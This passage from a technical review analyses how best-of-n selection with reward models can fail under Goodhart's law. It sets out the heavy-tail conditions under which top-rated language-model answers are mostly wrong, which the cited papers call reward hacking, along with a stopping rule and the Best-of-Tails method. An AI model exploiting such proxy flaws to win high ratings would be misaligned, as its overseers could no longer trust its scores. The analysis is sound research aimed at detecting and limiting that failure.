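In one of Kwa and colleagues' own examples, dependence between the goal and the error breaks the result, even though the error has a light tail and averages zero at every value of the goal. The goal is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The error is Gaussian with standard deviation 2 for candidates with a goal between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The highest scores nearly all come from the noisy middle group, so the goal stops improving. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average goal at 0. It should be 1, because candidates in the noisy group with goals near 1 need less error to reach a high score, but this correction doesn't change their conclusion.

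Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two specific cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variances a and b, and covariance c. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the average goal is about

m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The multiplier has the same sign as a + c, the covariance between goal and score. So in the Gaussian case, if a proxy is positively correlated with the goal over all candidates, a higher score still predicts a better goal value among the top scorers. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, and a higher score predicts a worse goal value, both among ordinary candidates and at the top.

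Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between goal and score within the selected group tends to zero. With equal variances and no covariance, the correlation is 0.71 over all candidates but only 0.25 within the top thousandth. They call this case benign because the average goal still rises. The correlation falls because the selected scores are so close together that their differences carry little information. A weak correlation among the top candidates is therefore poor evidence that selection has failed.

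In the second case, the goal is exponential with mean 1, and the error follows a power law with large errors concentrated among candidates with small goals. The average goal now falls towards 0, its lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise the surprising detail that a lighter power-law tail makes the goal fall faster as the threshold rises. This comes mostly from measuring selection by the threshold. A lighter tail also makes candidates above a given threshold rarer, and the two effects cancel, so for large n the winner's average goal is about 2/n whatever the tail index.

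El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an even worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance for every candidate but a thicker tail for candidates with very low goal values. The average goal value of the selected candidates can then fall without limit. These examples show what can happen, but each depends on a particular relationship between goal and error that someone would have to find in real data.

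### Correct and incorrect answers as competitors

The question is simpler for problems with a right answer, because the goal takes only two values. Yano and colleagues treat best-of-n on such problems as a comparison of two maxima. If a single answer is correct with probability p, then n answers contain about np correct and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. The search succeeds when the highest rating among the correct answers exceeds the highest among the incorrect ones.

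What happens at n = 2 depends on ordinary comparisons. Let q be the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher rating than a random incorrect one. A second draw then changes the success rate by

p(1 − p)(2q − 1),

so it helps when q is above one half. What happens at very large n depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. If both groups have Gaussian ratings with different means and spreads, there are four combinations.

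| Higher average rating | Wider spread | Success rate as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | rises at first, then falls towards 0 |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | falls towards 0 |

Yano and colleagues call the third combination reward hacking. If a heavy tail in the overall ratings comes from the correct answers, it is therefore no reason to avoid a large search.

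To estimate where the trend turns, they set the leading terms of the two best ratings equal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and incorrect answers:

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a mean gap of 1, the result is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread.

| σ_w − σ_c | n* |
|---|---|
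| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | about 260 |
| 0.2 | about 270,000 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10^21 |

If both spreads are near 1, 100 ratings of each kind give the difference with a standard error of about 0.1. A change of that size in the difference is enough to move the result between 260 and 270,000.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover, not the exact best n. To see how rough it can be, suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have ratings with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect ones have ratings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3, so n* is about 260. When the winning rating is s, the chance that the winner is correct is the share of correct answers among all those rated s. Averaging this share over the distribution of the winning rating gives the success rate.

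| n | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 260 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 14% |

Accuracy peaks at about 15 answers, and searching beats taking a single answer until n is a little over 3,000. In Yano and colleagues' simulations, n* was close to the best n, but here it is neither the peak nor the point where searching becomes worse than taking a single answer.

They also find that when the correct answers have the heavier tail and ratings are Gaussian, the failure rate falls only as a power of n, instead of exponentially as with a perfect selector. With r = σ_c/σ_w, the Gumbel approximation gives an exponent of 2(r − 1), while a more exact calculation in the same paper gives r² − 1, both up to slowly changing factors. For r = 1.5 these are 1 and 1.25, so the discrepancy does not vanish for large n. It arises because the Gumbel approximation treats the Gaussian tail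 as exponential, which is too inaccurate for the extreme scores that matter here.

### Tests on real ratings

Yano and colleagues used an existing collection of answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They had six reward models rate the answers, then simulated best-of-n by drawing n answers at a time from each set of 10,000.

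The ratings often fit the reward-hacking pattern. In three sets of problems reported in detail, correct answers had the higher average rating for all six reward models, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16 of the 18 combinations of reward model and problem set. Among individual pairs, 71% had both features.

Overall accuracy nevertheless kept rising up to the largest search tested. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version of the Skywork reward model, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. This is consistent with the theory, because n* is extremely large when the two spreads are close. Calculated from the average means and variances, n* is about 18 for one reward model on one set of problems and about 10^44 for another.

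Accuracy falls in a subset of pairs where reward hacking occurs, dropping from 15.7% to 4.9% with the same Qwen reward model. The researchers selected these pairs because they showed reward hacking, so some fall was guaranteed. Draws of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 also keep returning the same few top-rated answers, so at that size the result for any one pair depends on very few answers.

The Gaussian assumption is doubtful too. For one reward model, RAMO, a Gaussian passed a goodness-of-fit test on 47% of the sets of correct answers and about 5% of the sets of incorrect ones. A test on thousands of ratings can reject a Gaussian over small departures, but n* depends on the tail, where they matter most.

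The paper turns the theory into a stopping rule that doesn't need to know which answers are correct:

1. Draw at least 32 answers and fit a mixture of two Gaussians to their ratings.
2. Treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers.
3. If the other component has the wider spread, compute n* and stop once the search has drawn that many. Otherwise continue to the planned n.

For four reward models with a planned n of 8,192, the rule saved between 21% and 32% of the draws and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the reward-hacking subset, it helped only partly. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, it raised accuracy at n = 8,192 from 5.7% to 11.6%, while stopping at 32 answers gave 19.0%. The rule also assumes that correct answers have the higher average rating, which was false for 11% of the pairs.

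### Best-of-Tails

A searcher can keep all n candidates and choose among them less aggressively, instead of stopping early. Hsu and colleagues do this with Best-of-Tails, which sets the degree of caution separately for each prompt.

The method scales ratings to lie between 0 and 1, then applies the Hill estimator to the reciprocals of the gaps below 1, using about the √n highest ratings. The result, κ, corresponds to 1/β in the endpoint law, so a large κ means that many answers have ratings near 1.

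Next, the method converts κ into a number between 1 and 2,

a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median κ over all prompts. Finally, it picks an answer at random, giving an answer with rating r a weight of

(1 + (a − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(a − 1)),

where λ is a constant that sets how strongly the choice favours high ratings. As a approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(r/λ), the softer version of best-of-n that Khalaf and colleagues study. At a = 2 it is a straight line in r. With λ = 0.1, an answer rated 1 is 148 times as likely to win as an answer rated 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.9 times as likely at a = 1.5, and 1.8 times as likely under the linear rule.

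Hsu and colleagues justify the switch with an upper bound on how much true quality a selection rule loses. The bound is smaller for the exponential rule, which is better at picking out a rare good answer, when few answers are near the ceiling, and smaller for the linear rule, which limits the damage from overrated answers, when many are. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a rule loses less.

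The experiments on Best-of-Tails covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. Ordinary best-of-n usually gained accuracy at first and later lost some of it while the ratings kept climbing. The linear rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails did better than both in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B on competition mathematics with one of the reward models, and roughly matched the better of the two in others. A test on open-ended requests gave a similar pattern, though it used a second reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

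The estimate of κ is noisy. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples of fewer than 50 answers. For samples that small, the method uses about seven ratings, and κ has a standard error of nearly 40%. Even with 1,024 answers, the standard error is about 18%. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula for a is a heuristic and that ratings with several peaks, such as those Faria and Smith plotted, can make the estimate inaccurate.

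Another limitation, which a larger sample wouldn't remove, is that κ doesn't depend on which answers are good. Suppose the labels in the worked example with two Gaussian groups were swapped, so that the wider group was the correct one. The distribution of ratings would stay the same, and so would any tail estimate based on it, but the success rate at a million candidates would rise from 14% to 86%. Telling these two cases apart requires checking some of the highest-rated answers against the true goal.
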